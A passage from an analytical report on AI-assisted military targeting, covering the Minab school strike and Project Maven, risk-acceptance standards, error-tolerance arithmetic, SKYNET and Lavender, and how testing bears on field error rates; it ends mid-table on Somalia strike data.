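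Some CENTCOM staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence about a target. The Chinese summary quotes a Palantir spokesperson as replying that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. A statement of assumptions is meant to expose this kind of mismatch. If each recommendation had carried the line "Maven has not checked whether this record is current", the staff would have known that they still had to check it themselves. *Automation bias* means accepting a machine's output without checking it enough, but here some of the staff apparently believed that the machine had done the checking.

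### What officials have confirmed

The claims about AI have much weaker public support than the claims about the strike itself.

| Claim | Public basis |
|---|---|
| A US missile hit the school | The UN mission's finding; an admiral's testimony that the attack "correlated" with a US strike; press reports of a preliminary military inquiry |
| The school was the intended point of impact | The UN mission's finding; Amnesty's analysis of images and video |
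| Planners relied on an outdated classification | Press reports of the preliminary inquiry; civil society groups cited by the UN mission |
| Maven recommended the site and staff trusted it too much | Anonymous people involved in the unpublished Pentagon review |

The admiral was Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, who testified to Congress in May. He also said the investigation was complex because the school was on an active cruise-missile base, but satellite images show that the school had been separated from the base by its own walls and gates for about ten years. President Trump said in June that he did not think the missile was American. EconoTimes reported on 23 October that the Pentagon had still not published its findings and that, according to Bloomberg, senior officials planned to wait until after the November elections.

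The UN mission, a panel of independent experts, reported on 17 September. It concluded that the US had failed "to do everything feasible to verify that it was a military objective" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. EconoTimes quotes a different offence, making a civilian object the object of attack, but the other reports agree on the indiscriminate attack. The findings are not legally binding. The US did not respond to the mission's requests for information, and the White House and State Department rejected the report.

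According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, the mission called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence" and attributed it to recklessness. Just Security had argued earlier, from the preliminary findings, that a mistake caused by outdated database entries would fall well short of the intent required for a war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court. It thought a US military prosecution for dereliction of duty was more realistic. The two disagree partly about the legal standard, but it also matters whether anyone who approved the target had seen how old the classification was. Only records of what those people saw could establish that.

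### What an explanation of the model would have revealed

It is not clear from the reporting which part of Maven recommended the school. If it was a program that ranks sites on an existing list, a faithful explanation (one that names the factors that produced the output) might have been "IRGC naval facility, high priority for the first day". A planner would have had no cause to doubt this, because it is a sensible reason to attack an IRGC naval facility. Similarly, the harvester's high threat ranking made sense once the detector had classified it as a tank.

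Suppose instead that a language model summarised the files on the site. An explanation could have shown which passages each sentence of the summary was based on. But if the model had no access to the tool that held the analyst's 2019 note, the explanation could not have revealed that the note was missing, because an explanation covers only the information that went into an output.

An explanation of the model would have been more useful if an image model had examined a recent picture and labelled the building military. A display that marked the old outline of the base, but nothing on the playground, might have made an analyst look again. Nothing in the reporting suggests that an image model was used this way. On the evidence so far, an explanation of the model would have helped only if it had also shown where the label came from and how old it was, which are both matters of traceability.

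### What a data trail would have revealed

Tracing the recommendation back to its source would have revealed a classification at least ten years out of date. If 1% of the buildings on a target list passed into civilian use each year, about 9.6% of ten-year-old entries would be wrong (1 − 0.99¹⁰), and a list of 1,000 such entries would contain about 96 civilian buildings. The real rate is unknown, but a planner who saw the date would have had a reason to check the school.

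Conventional software can do this check without AI, by comparing the date of each entry's last confirmation with a limit and holding back entries that are too old. The US military also had the means to check the records. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. If an analyst needed half an hour to compare each record with a recent image, the work would take 170 hours a day, or about 21 people on eight-hour shifts. Analysts could also have checked fixed sites, such as the Minab compound, before the war began.

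A review date alone can mislead, though. Analysts had reviewed the building several times, so a system that recorded only the date of the latest review might have shown a recent date beside the old label. The trail would have to include what each reviewer looked at and concluded.

A data trail would also not have led to the 2019 note. It traces the information that contributed to an output, and the note contributed nothing because the two systems were not connected. To find it, someone would have had to search for evidence against the classification. The military has an optional process, called target vetting, for checking the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip this on the first day of a campaign, but The Decoder reports that it is still unclear whether CENTCOM used it.

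A record of how a decision was made can prevent the next mistake only if it reaches people who can act on it. CNN's sources said in July that the first two stages of the damage assessment had pointed to US responsibility within a week. The usual third stage, a fuller DIA review of the intelligence, had not begun by early July. Investigators had interviewed people involved in the strike, but CENTCOM let only a handful of officers see the results, even though commanders still attacking Iran could have used them. A US official replied that the separate investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that CENTCOM needed more time because the failures went back years.

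CENTCOM eventually changed its methods. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, relaying a September Bloomberg report, describes dozens of changes to Maven by CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir. The platform can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. CENTCOM has also added more publicly available information and tightened its rules for rechecking planned targets before a strike.

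These changes directly address the failure at Minab but leave one of its causes in place, because Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If Maven flags a building as a school and nobody updates the official entry, the correction will stay in one tool and never reach the database, as happened with the analyst's note. The new checks could also miss the signs of a school, and staff who see no warning may then conclude that the building is military.

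### When the model itself is at fault

An investigator can trace the Minab error to a record that a person can read and see is wrong. The harvester error traces back to the model, so an investigator could have every record, including a log showing that an analyst approved the label after 20 seconds, and still not know what the detector responded to. The investigator would know where the error entered the process but not when it would happen again.

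This limits the third view more than Minab alone would suggest, because Maven's image models do make errors of their own. Air Force Times repeats a 2024 report that put their accuracy at about 60%. According to Airwars, which monitors civilian casualties, CENTCOM's chief technology officer publicly credited Maven's algorithms with helping to identify targets for earlier strikes in Iraq. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty from those strikes, but there is no public evidence that a wrong label caused it. A good trail could show whether the software had flagged the object that was hit, but not why it did so.

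Language models make decisions harder to trace in practice. To rerun a question that a planner put to Claude in February, an investigator needs the planner's question and documents and the same version of the model. The Pentagon has since labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over contract terms, and Pentagon vendors must remove Claude from the products they supply to it. Unless someone keeps a working copy, investigators tracing decisions from the first day of the war will be unable to rerun the model used in some of them. Even with a copy, they may get a different answer, because language models usually generate text partly at random.

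When the model is at fault, an investigation still has to start with the trail. Engineers need the original image and the exact model version to test whether the pipe caused the label, and the trail supplies both. If it did, they can look for other long pipes in the test images and count how often the detector got those wrong. To decide whether that count is acceptable, they need to know what error rate the approving authority had agreed to, and for which conditions.

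## How an acceptable error rate is set

An *error tolerance* is the rate and kind of error that a responsible authority accepts for a stated use under stated conditions. None of the military rules or bills described so far gives a figure for one. Coons and Reed's summary mentions a reliability threshold without a number, and Boothby leaves his trust thresholds to national policy. Officials instead set tolerances for each programme, mostly in two kinds of document. A requirements document states how well a system must perform, and a risk assessment states what harm its remaining errors could do and who has accepted that risk.

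### Performance requirements since the 2025 reform

For 22 years, American requirements for major military systems went through a process called the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS). A service that wanted a new system wrote a Capability Development Document, which typically gave each key measure of performance two values, a threshold the system had to reach and a more ambitious objective. For a tank detector, the threshold might be to find at least 90% of tanks while reporting no more than 5% of other vehicles as tanks.

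Defense Secretary Hegseth abolished the JCIDS requirements process in August 2025. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* gave officials 120 days to rescind the JCIDS manuals. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*, the services again set their own requirements, while a joint council ranks the main operational problems each year.

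The U.S. Air Force's *Interim Air Force Guidance for Requirements Process* (2026) replaces JCIDS documents with a System Attribute Requirements Document, which lists the performance a system needs, including the "minimum viable attributes" of the first version delivered. The command that will lead the work drafts it, a board reviews it electronically, and the director of capability development or someone more senior validates it. Sponsors may finish in the old format any documents they had already begun, so JCIDS thresholds will probably govern some systems for years.

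Many software features can start at a minimum standard and improve in later versions. A first version that finds 70% of tanks may still be useful, and a later one can find 90%. This approach suits false positives less well, because civilians bear the first version's errors from the day a unit starts using it.

The Air Force memo also requires sponsors to continue addressing force protection, survivability, sustainment, energy, interoperability and exportability. None of these attributes concerns how often a system misidentifies something, so a limit on false positives will exist only if a sponsor writes one. For urgent combat needs, the air commander can also waive operational test requirements and accept a less mature technology, so a detector could reach a war zone before anyone had measured its errors under similar conditions.

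### Severity, probability and rank

A system that meets its requirement still makes errors, and American programmes decide whether the resulting risk is tolerable through a separate procedure, set out in the U.S. Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. The standard defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation". This definition sets no numerical limit, and a risk becomes acceptable when someone of the right rank signs for it.

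To find the right rank, engineers place each possible accident in one of four severity categories. "Catastrophic" includes any death, permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. "Critical" includes permanent partial disability and injuries that may put three or more people in hospital. "Marginal" covers injuries that cost working days, and "negligible" covers anything less. The engineers then assign each accident a probability level, from "frequent" down to "improbable", which generally means a chance of less than one in a million. Severity and probability together determine the level of risk.

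| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The standard defers to the Pentagon's acquisition instructions on how senior an official must be to accept each level of risk. Traditionally, a programme manager can accept low and medium risks. Serious risks go to a programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, and high risks go to the service's acquisition executive. A representative of the users must also agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. All of this must happen before the system exposes people to the hazard.

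Suppose a detector raises 50 alerts a day and one of them is wrong. Analysts catch 19 out of 20 wrong alerts, and a final check before a strike catches 99 out of 100 of those the analysts miss. One wrong strike will then get through about every 2,000 days. A force with 20 such detectors can expect one every 100 days. The standard calls an accident "occasional" if it will occur several times across a fleet, and a wrong strike can kill, so the risk is high.

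That estimate depends heavily on the final check. If the person checking looks at the same image and tends to make the same mistake, they might catch only half of the remaining errors. The force would then make a wrong strike every two days instead of every 100, although the detector's own error rate had not changed. The matrix rates both risks as high, so an acquisition executive who reads only the rating will miss the fiftyfold difference, even though the standard requires programmes to record the numbers behind their probability levels.

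The severity scale is just as coarse at the top, where a strike that kills one farmer and a strike that kills everyone in a school are both rated catastrophic. The standard also did not mention civilian harm by name until September 2023, in a change that Hales (2023) describes in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*. Programmes must now identify any requirements for reducing civilian harm that apply to their system. The Pentagon wanted to encourage features such as a way to abort a weapon after launch. The revised standard, listed as the U.S. Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), is still the active version. Hales mentions no change to the severity categories or the matrix.

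The standard treats software differently because the probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot come from historical data. Engineers therefore consider the severity of the possible accident and how much control the software has over the hardware, and do more rigorous analysis and testing as these increase. This reasoning only partly fits learned systems. Testers can measure a detector's error rate on a set of images, although the figure may not hold for other images. The degree of control is also a poor guide to the risk from decision-support software, which controls no weapon but may strongly influence the person who does. At Minab, some staff reportedly trusted Maven's recommendations too much.

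Under the standard, removing a hazard by design is preferable to warning people about it. The standard also advises against relying only on procedures and training when an accident could be catastrophic or critical. If a detector mistakes harvesters for tanks, telling crews to distrust it near wheat fields would therefore not be enough by itself. If field reports later reveal a new hazard, or show that a known risk is higher than people thought, the appropriate authority has to accept the revised risk. A wrong output can thus reopen the original decision, provided that somebody recognises it as evidence of a new hazard.

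Kapusta and colleagues want officials to consider in this decision both the known remaining risks and the risks that come from an incomplete understanding of them, such as uncertainty about how a detector will perform in a landscape where nobody has tested it.

### British risk owners

The UK Ministry of Defence also declines to set a general figure for acceptable error. In JSP 936, it says that confidence in a system must match how much people rely on it, and that risk owners must judge throughout the system's life whether there is enough evidence for that confidence. Project teams must set performance targets for the intended operating conditions. The more serious the consequences of failure, the more confidence their tests must give that the system meets those targets.

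Each use of AI also needs an ethical risk rating, which combines likelihood and impact and determines who can approve it.

| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The ministry's second permanent secretary, or exceptionally ministers |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation concerned, such as one of the services |

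The rating covers the residual risk, meaning what remains if the safeguards work as intended. The assumed quality of the human check therefore matters as much as it did in the American example. JSP 936 recommends that teams examine this assumption by establishing how much the AI's advice influences operators and by identifying other sources of information. When one organisation hands a system over to another, the responsible senior officer in the receiving organisation must understand and accept the risk of using it. An infantry unit therefore should not inherit a tolerance that intelligence analysts agreed for a different purpose.

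Where AI replaces an existing method, the team must consider whether the old performance targets are still acceptable. If they are, it may be enough to show that the new system is "globally at least equivalent". This is a sensible starting point, since it would be perverse to ban a detector that errs 3% of the time if the analysts it replaced erred 5% of the time. But an overall comparison can hide a change in who suffers from the errors. Suppose 40 of 1,000 vehicles are ambulances. Analysts misidentify 50 vehicles, including two ambulances. The detector misidentifies only 30, but 12 of them are ambulances, six times as many as the analysts misidentified.

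### How sure to be before acting

Decision theory offers a simple rule that connects an acceptable error rate, which describes errors over many cases, to an operator's decision about what to do with a single vehicle.

Let *p* be the probability that the vehicle is a real target. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive, here a strike on something that is not a target, and C_FN the cost of a false negative, here letting a real target go. If the commander strikes, there is a probability of 1 − *p* that the strike is wrong, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. If the commander does not strike, the expected cost is *p* × C_FN. Striking has the lower expected cost when

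(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN

Adding *p* × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < *p* × (C_FP + C_FN), and therefore

*p* > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

If a wrong strike counts 50 times as much as a missed target, *p* must exceed 50 ÷ 51, or about 0.98.

| Cost of a wrong strike compared with a missed target | Probability needed |
|---|---|
| One fiftieth | 0.02 |
| Equal | 0.50 |
| 10 times | 0.91 |
| 50 times | 0.98 |
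| 1,000 times | 0.999 |

The top row is closer to missile defence over an empty sea, where firing at nothing wastes an interceptor but failing to fire may lose the ship. The harvester's score of "tank, 94%" would pass the test at a ratio of ten to one but fail at fifty to one. This assumes that 94% is a true probability, which softmax confidence often isn't.

The rule also gives the ratio implied by an existing threshold. A force that attacks whenever *p* exceeds 0.9 acts as if a wrong strike were at most nine times as bad as a missed target, whether or not anyone chose that ratio. Writing the ratio down would at least let a minister or a general disagree with it.

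Besides striking or doing nothing, commanders can often check the target again. Suppose a missed target counts as a loss of 1 unit, a wrong strike as 50, and the time lost to a check that always gives the right answer as 0.1. If the probability *p* that the target is valid is 0.94, the expected loss is 3.0 from striking, 0.94 from doing nothing and 0.1 from checking. Striking at once has a lower expected loss than checking only when *p* exceeds 0.998. It is therefore reasonable to set a much stricter threshold for striking when a quick and reliable check is available.

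### Why the law is not a cost calculation

Under the formula, a large enough military loss can outweigh any amount of doubt. If a commander believed that letting a missile launcher escape was 20 times as bad as hitting the wrong vehicle, the formula would favour a strike even if the probability that the vehicle was a launcher was just 5%. The law of armed conflict does not allow this, because the duties of distinction and verification, and the presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt, apply even when striking has the lower expected harm.

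The proportionality rule weighs civilian harm against military advantage, but only for attacks on military objectives, so a commander cannot use the advantage to make up for weak evidence that the target is one. Even if a vehicle is certainly a launcher, striking it may be unlawful because it is parked beside a crowded hospital.

The formula is more useful for decisions with less at stake. When a detector only asks an analyst to look at an image, a false alarm takes a minute of the analyst's time. If missing a launcher is as bad as 100 false alarms, the detector should raise an alert whenever the probability that the image shows a launcher exceeds about 1%. A unit can reasonably tolerate many wrong alerts from a system used this way. The same alerts become dangerous if someone later uses them, at the same threshold, to choose targets.

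### When targets are rare

The probability that an alert is right depends on the *base rate*, the share of examined vehicles that are targets. Suppose a detector examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. It detects 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900 vehicles as launchers.

- Launchers reported: 100 × 0.90 = 90
- Other vehicles reported: 9,900 × 0.05 = 495

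Of the 585 reports, only 90 are right, which is 15%. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of targets detected and *f* the share of other objects wrongly reported, then

share of reports that are right = (*b* × *d*) ÷ (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The mix of vehicles in a test can easily conceal this. If half of the 10,000 vehicles in the test set were launchers, the same detector would produce 4,500 correct reports and 250 wrong ones, so 95% of its reports would be right.

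A contract that limits the "error rate" to 5% is ambiguous, because in the case with 100 launchers the term could refer to at least four different figures.

| What the rate counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Other vehicles reported as launchers | 495 ÷ 9,900 | 5% |
| Launchers missed | 10 ÷ 100 | 10% |
| All vehicles judged wrongly | 505 ÷ 10,000 | 5.05% |
| Reports that are wrong | 495 ÷ 585 | 85% |

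An analyst who has to act on the detector's reports needs to know what share of them are false. The manufacturer cannot supply that figure without knowing where the force will use the detector. The overall error rate is particularly misleading. If 100 of 10,000 objects are launchers, a program that never reported anything would misjudge only those 100, an error rate of 1%.

To meet the 0.98 threshold, the detector could produce no more than 1.8 wrong reports for every 90 correct ones, which means misreporting one ordinary vehicle in 5,500 instead of one in 20. Adding further checks is usually easier. If a second sensor had the same detection and error rates and made its mistakes independently, requiring both to agree would leave 81 correct reports and about 25 wrong ones. Adding a third such sensor would leave about 73 correct reports and one wrong one, just over the threshold, but the force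 would miss about 27 of the 100 launchers. If the sensors tend to make the same mistakes, the extra checks will remove far fewer wrong reports.

### The NSA's SKYNET slides

The US National Security Agency (NSA) had a much rarer kind of target: al-Qaeda couriers. Slides that The Intercept published in 2015 describe SKYNET, a program that analysed mobile-phone records to find them. It scored phone users on their travel and on habits such as swapping SIM cards. Commentators drew attention to a false positive rate of just 0.008% in the slides.

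At a false-positive rate of 0.008 percent, the NSA's program would wrongly flag 800 of every 10 million phone users. If those 10 million included 100 couriers and the program found them all, eight out of nine people flagged would be innocent. The rate was also uncertain, because the NSA had few known couriers to build and test the model with. A model fitted to so few examples can learn their peculiarities instead of what couriers have in common.

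One slide gave a very high score to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, and labelled him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood. He denied belonging to either. A journalist who travels to meet militants may well have phone records that resemble a courier's, so the same error seems likely to recur with other reporters on the same beat. An error rate of 0.008% does not show whether errors are concentrated in a group like this.

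How much harm the program did is disputed. In February 2016 Ars Technica wrote in a headline that SKYNET "may be killing thousands of innocent people". Bruce Schneier, a security expert, told the site that such an error rate would be low for an advertiser, whose mistakes only show people the wrong advertisement, but that a government's mistakes kill innocent people. Two days later Martin Robbins questioned the headline in The Guardian. His doubt is justified, because the slides concern finding couriers, whom an agency may prefer to follow to their leaders, and do not show that anyone ordered a strike based on a score. The program's reported links to drone operations made a fatal mistake possible, but they are not evidence of thousands of deaths. The arithmetic shows how many people might wrongly come under suspicion, not how many were killed.

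### The error rate reported for Lavender

The clearest public report of a military accepting a specific error rate concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published the accounts of six unnamed intelligence officers and shared them with The Guardian. The officers described Lavender, an AI-powered database that at one point listed as many as 37,000 Palestinian men as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said the military checked a sample, found the list about 90% accurate, and then approved its wide use for recommending targets.

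If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 men were on the list by mistake. This figure needs no base-rate correction, because a sample drawn from the list directly measures the share of wrong entries. But the published accounts do not explain how the military chose the sample or what counted as an accurate entry. The 10% error rate covers only whether each man belonged to an armed group, so it does not estimate the share of civilians among the dead. The officers said that the military often bombed low-ranking suspects at home, where their families could die with them.

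The figure would matter less if someone checked every name thoroughly. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target and added nothing as a human except a "stamp of approval". Another defended the practice, arguing that it was not worth spending much time on a junior militant and that one had to accept the AI's margin of error. That officer was weighing an analyst's time against a man's life, and perhaps the lives of his family.

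The Israeli military rejected the account, saying that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. The two accounts conflict over what the system was, but not entirely over how people used it, since officers under pressure can reduce a required examination to 20 seconds. The testimony of six people with first-hand knowledge is substantial evidence of what happened in at least some units, but weaker evidence of what senior commanders formally approved. The records that could settle this are not public.

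If the officers are right, the weakest point is using a sample's error rate to judge an individual. A commander who knows that one name in ten is wrong, but not which ones, has reason to doubt every name until someone checks it, and approving the whole list doesn't remove that doubt.

Measuring such a rate properly also requires records of the cases that people rejected. An American review of Israel's 2021 campaign in Gaza found that a related system, the Gospel, had data on what was a target but lacked data on what was not, because the Israeli military had discarded intelligence that analysts had examined and rejected. Without those cases, developers and testers have little data for training a model to recognize non-targets or for measuring how often it mistakes them for targets.

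### Counting errors against a tolerance

Once a system is in use, its errors arrive a few at a time, and somebody has to decide whether there are too many. Suppose an authority has accepted that 2% of a detector's labels may be wrong, and a unit checks 200 of them against what the vehicles turned out to be. It should expect four errors, but chance alone will sometimes produce more or fewer. If errors are independent, the probability of exactly *k* errors in *n* labels is

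(number of ways to choose *k* labels from *n*) × *r*^*k* × (1 − *r*)^(*n* − *k*)

where *r* is the true error rate. Adding up these probabilities shows how surprising a result would be.

| Errors in 200 labels | Chance of at least this many if the true rate is 2% | Chance if the true rate is 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37% | 90% |
| 7 | 11% | 69% |
| 9 | 2% | 41% |

Five errors are no cause for alarm. If the detector were meeting its tolerance, it would make nine or more errors only about 2% of the time, so nine is a reasonable threshold for suspecting that it isn't.

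As the last column shows, a detector that errs twice as often as the authority agreed would still make fewer than nine errors 59% of the time, and the unit would probably go on using it. Larger samples make this less likely. With 1,000 labels, the equivalent limit is 30 errors, and a detector with a true error rate of 4% would stay below it only about 4% of the time. Repeated checks, however, make false alarms more likely. A unit that applies the nine-error rule every month to a detector that is meeting its tolerance has about a one-in-five chance of a false alarm within a year.

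The limit should also depend on the consequences of setting it too high or too low. Anyone using the nine-error rule assumes that the detector is sound until there is strong evidence against it. That may be right for a tool that sorts photographs for later study. If the tool contributes to strikes, a commander might investigate after six or seven errors and accept that many investigations will find no fault.

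### Four ambulances

Suppose the unit finds four errors in 200 vehicles, and all four are ambulances that the detector labelled as military vehicles. The overall error rate is 2%, as agreed. But if only 10 of the 200 vehicles were ambulances, the detector got 40% of the ambulances wrong.

This is very unlikely to be a coincidence. If the four errors had fallen at random among the 200 vehicles, the chance that all of them would be ambulances is the number of ways to choose four of the 10 ambulances divided by the number of ways to choose four of the 200 vehicles, which is 210 ÷ 64,684,950, or about one in 308,000. Trying many categories makes it more likely that reviewers will find a pattern by chance, but even if they had tried 1,000, the chance of finding one this strong in at least one category would be no more than about 0.3%.

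Weaker patterns deserve more caution. If 20 of the 200 vehicles were white vans, at least two of the four errors would be white vans by chance about 5% of the time. A reviewer who checked dozens of categories would expect to find a similar pattern even in a sound system.

The unit has grounds to object to the errors involving ambulances if the tolerance names kinds of error as well as a rate, but not if it is a single percentage.

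| Part of the tolerance | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use | Alerting analysts, who confirm each vehicle from an independent source |
| Conditions | Daylight, desert and farmland |
| Overall limit | 2% of labels wrong |
| Special limit | No more than one medical vehicle in 1,000 labelled as military |
| Reasons to investigate | Nine errors in 200 labels, or a single medical vehicle |
| Acceptance | Name and rank, date, and version of the model |

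An error on even one ambulance can justify an investigation, because if the detector were meeting the special limit, the chance of any error among 10 ambulances would be only 1%.

Counting errors can show that the detector has a problem with ambulances, but not which other vehicles the problem affects. An explanation may help identify them. If it suggests that the detector is responding to equipment on the roof, engineers can test this by editing the images, as they could with the harvester's pipe. If the labels change, the fault probably also affects unsampled vehicles with roof equipment, such as fire engines and television vans. The unit could then stop using the detector on all such vehicles before it misidentified one. If the labels don't change, the explanation was wrong or incomplete, and a restriction based on it would have given false reassurance.

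Kapusta and colleagues treat explainability as one possible means of controlling risk. It is most valuable when errors are few, because without it a unit would have to wait for more misidentified ambulances before it could find a statistical pattern. It adds much less if the four errors came from badly blurred pictures of four different vehicles, which is roughly what the authority should have expected when it accepted a 2% error rate.

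Under MIL-STD-882E, a newly discovered hazard to ambulances needs its own severity and probability ratings, and an official must sign to accept the risk. The official needs to know which vehicles the hazard affects, and that depends on its cause. If the cause is equipment on the roof, the hazard also affects other vehicles with that equipment. If the cause is something else, it would be wrong to define the hazard by roof equipment.

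## What testing can show about errors in the field

Wood's argument for relying on tested performance assumes that tests can show, before a force fields a system, that its errors will stay within the agreed tolerance. The amount of testing this takes can be calculated, as long as the system meets the same mix of cases in use as in the tests.

### How many flawless trials a claim needs

Suppose a detector has a true error rate of *r*, and the trials are independent, so that the result of one is no guide to the result of another. The chance that the detector gets one trial right is 1 − *r*, and the chance that it gets *n* right in a row is (1 − *r*)^*n*. After a flawless run, testers want to rule out error rates of *r* or more. By convention, they can do so with 95% confidence if such a rate would produce a flawless run no more than 5% of the time:

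(1 − *r*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *r*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *r*)

For an error rate of 1%, this is −2.9957 ÷ −0.01005, or just over 298, so the testers need 299 trials.

| Error rate to rule out | Flawless trials needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The number of trials is roughly 3 divided by the error rate, so a claim ten times as strict takes ten times as many.

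Many good detectors would fail such a test. A detector with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would complete 299 trials without an error only 22% of the time. To pass nine times out of ten, a detector would need an error rate of about 0.035%. Testers can allow one error, but they then need 473 trials to support the 1% claim.

Few learned systems can handle every kind of test input without a single error, so the bound is most useful for rare and serious errors. An authority that will accept no more than one medical vehicle in 1,000 being labelled as military needs 2,995 trials on medical vehicles without that error. If medical vehicles make up 5% of traffic, testers who photograph vehicles at random will need about 60,000 photographs to get that many.

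The trials must also be independent, and frames from the same drone video are not. Suppose testers have 300 images that show only 20 ambulances, 15 times each. If the detector tends to get all 15 images of an ambulance right or all 15 wrong, the testers have in effect run 20 trials. Even if the detector makes no errors, the test then rules out only error rates above about 14%.

### Conditions the tests left out

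In 2001 American troops in Afghanistan called in a strike using a device whose battery ran out. When the device restarted, it replaced the enemy's coordinates with its own position, and the missile hit the Americans. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a 2026 book on Maven, tells the story in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Hendrix (2026). Testers could have run 2,995 flawless trials with a charged battery and learned nothing about this fault.

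Suppose a detector passes 299 trials in summer, but snow makes up 10% of the conditions in which a unit uses it. The trials indicate an error rate of at most about 1% in the other 90% of conditions, but the rate in snow could be anything up to 100%, so the overall rate could be as high as 10.9%.

Testing every condition separately soon requires a very large number of trials. Twelve landscapes, four seasons and three camera angles make 144 combinations, and a 1% claim for each would take 43,056 trials. Browne and Bailey expect that an AI system may need thousands of simulated sorties or test cases, and warn that a system that passes in one scenario might not pass in others. Simulation makes large numbers of trials practical, but it covers only the conditions that programmers thought to include, so it is better at measuring known weaknesses than at finding unknown ones.

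A test result applies only to the version of the model that was tested, so a retrained model needs a new test. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson recounts that when Maven's models did badly in Ukraine in 2022, US staff had companies retrain them overnight. A computer can run the new version on 2,995 stored images before morning. But if the developers used the old version's mistakes on those images to guide the retraining, a good score may show only that they have fixed those mistakes. Each version needs some test images that its developers have never seen.

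In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026) warns that models trained on fixed data can quickly become obsolete as adversaries modify their equipment and use deception. Pierson, a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which interprets satellite images for the US government, complains that approval processes keep models from being updated. The complaint is fair, but those processes also give testers time to work. Commanders may have to choose between a well-tested model that no longer matches the enemy's equipment and tactics and a newer one that has had little testing.

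Deception also undermines the arithmetic, which holds only if the cases in use resemble a random draw from the cases in the test. Suppose that, of 1,000 ways to disguise a missile launcher, only one fools the detector. Random trials would suggest a miss rate of 0.1%. An enemy who discovers that disguise will put it on every launcher, and the detector will miss them all. Testers can ask a team to attack the system as an enemy would, but the result depends on how inventive the team is, and no formula gives the number of attempts needed.

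### Maven's accuracy record

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven date from early 2024. *NYT* (York, 2024), a Kyiv Independent article, repeats Bloomberg's report that soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven's rate was about 60%, and 30% in snow. A commander who knew only the 60% figure would have expected twice as many correct identifications in a Ukrainian winter as Maven actually made.

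The article does not give the number of images behind these percentages. If there were 100, chance could move the 60% by about ten points either way, which is much less than the gap between Maven and the soldiers. The article also doesn't report how often Maven mistook other objects for tanks, which largely determines how many alerts are false where tanks are rare.

Accounts of Manson's book describe similar drops in performance. According to the review *Point, click, destroy*, models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan fell to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The models also struggled with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that detections by Maven's models were wrong more than half the time even in Somalia, although developers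 had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there.

Maven has changed a great deal since then, so these figures are out of date. More recent assessments are mixed. Pierson calls computer vision a mature technology that institutions have been slow to adopt. Manson told Bateman in March 2026 that automatic target recognition had not succeeded on the drones the US was developing for a possible war with China. In demonstrations, Maven's models could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, but spray on a small boat's camera could interrupt the tracking of a ship. The two assessments concern different uses, and neither updates the 60% figure or establishes how accurate Maven was when US forces used it in Iran.

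These drops still support the case for testing, because people found them by measuring and didn't need an explanation of the model to learn that it did badly in snow. But they are a reason not to rely on a test from one theatre when approving a system for another.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia

Field results could in principle answer questions that testing before deployment cannot. In *Maven's dawn*, a study for Airwars published on 18 November, Shabibi (2026) tried to use them by comparing alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after US forces introduced Maven there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts in the first three rows below, and the last row is calculated from them.

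| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

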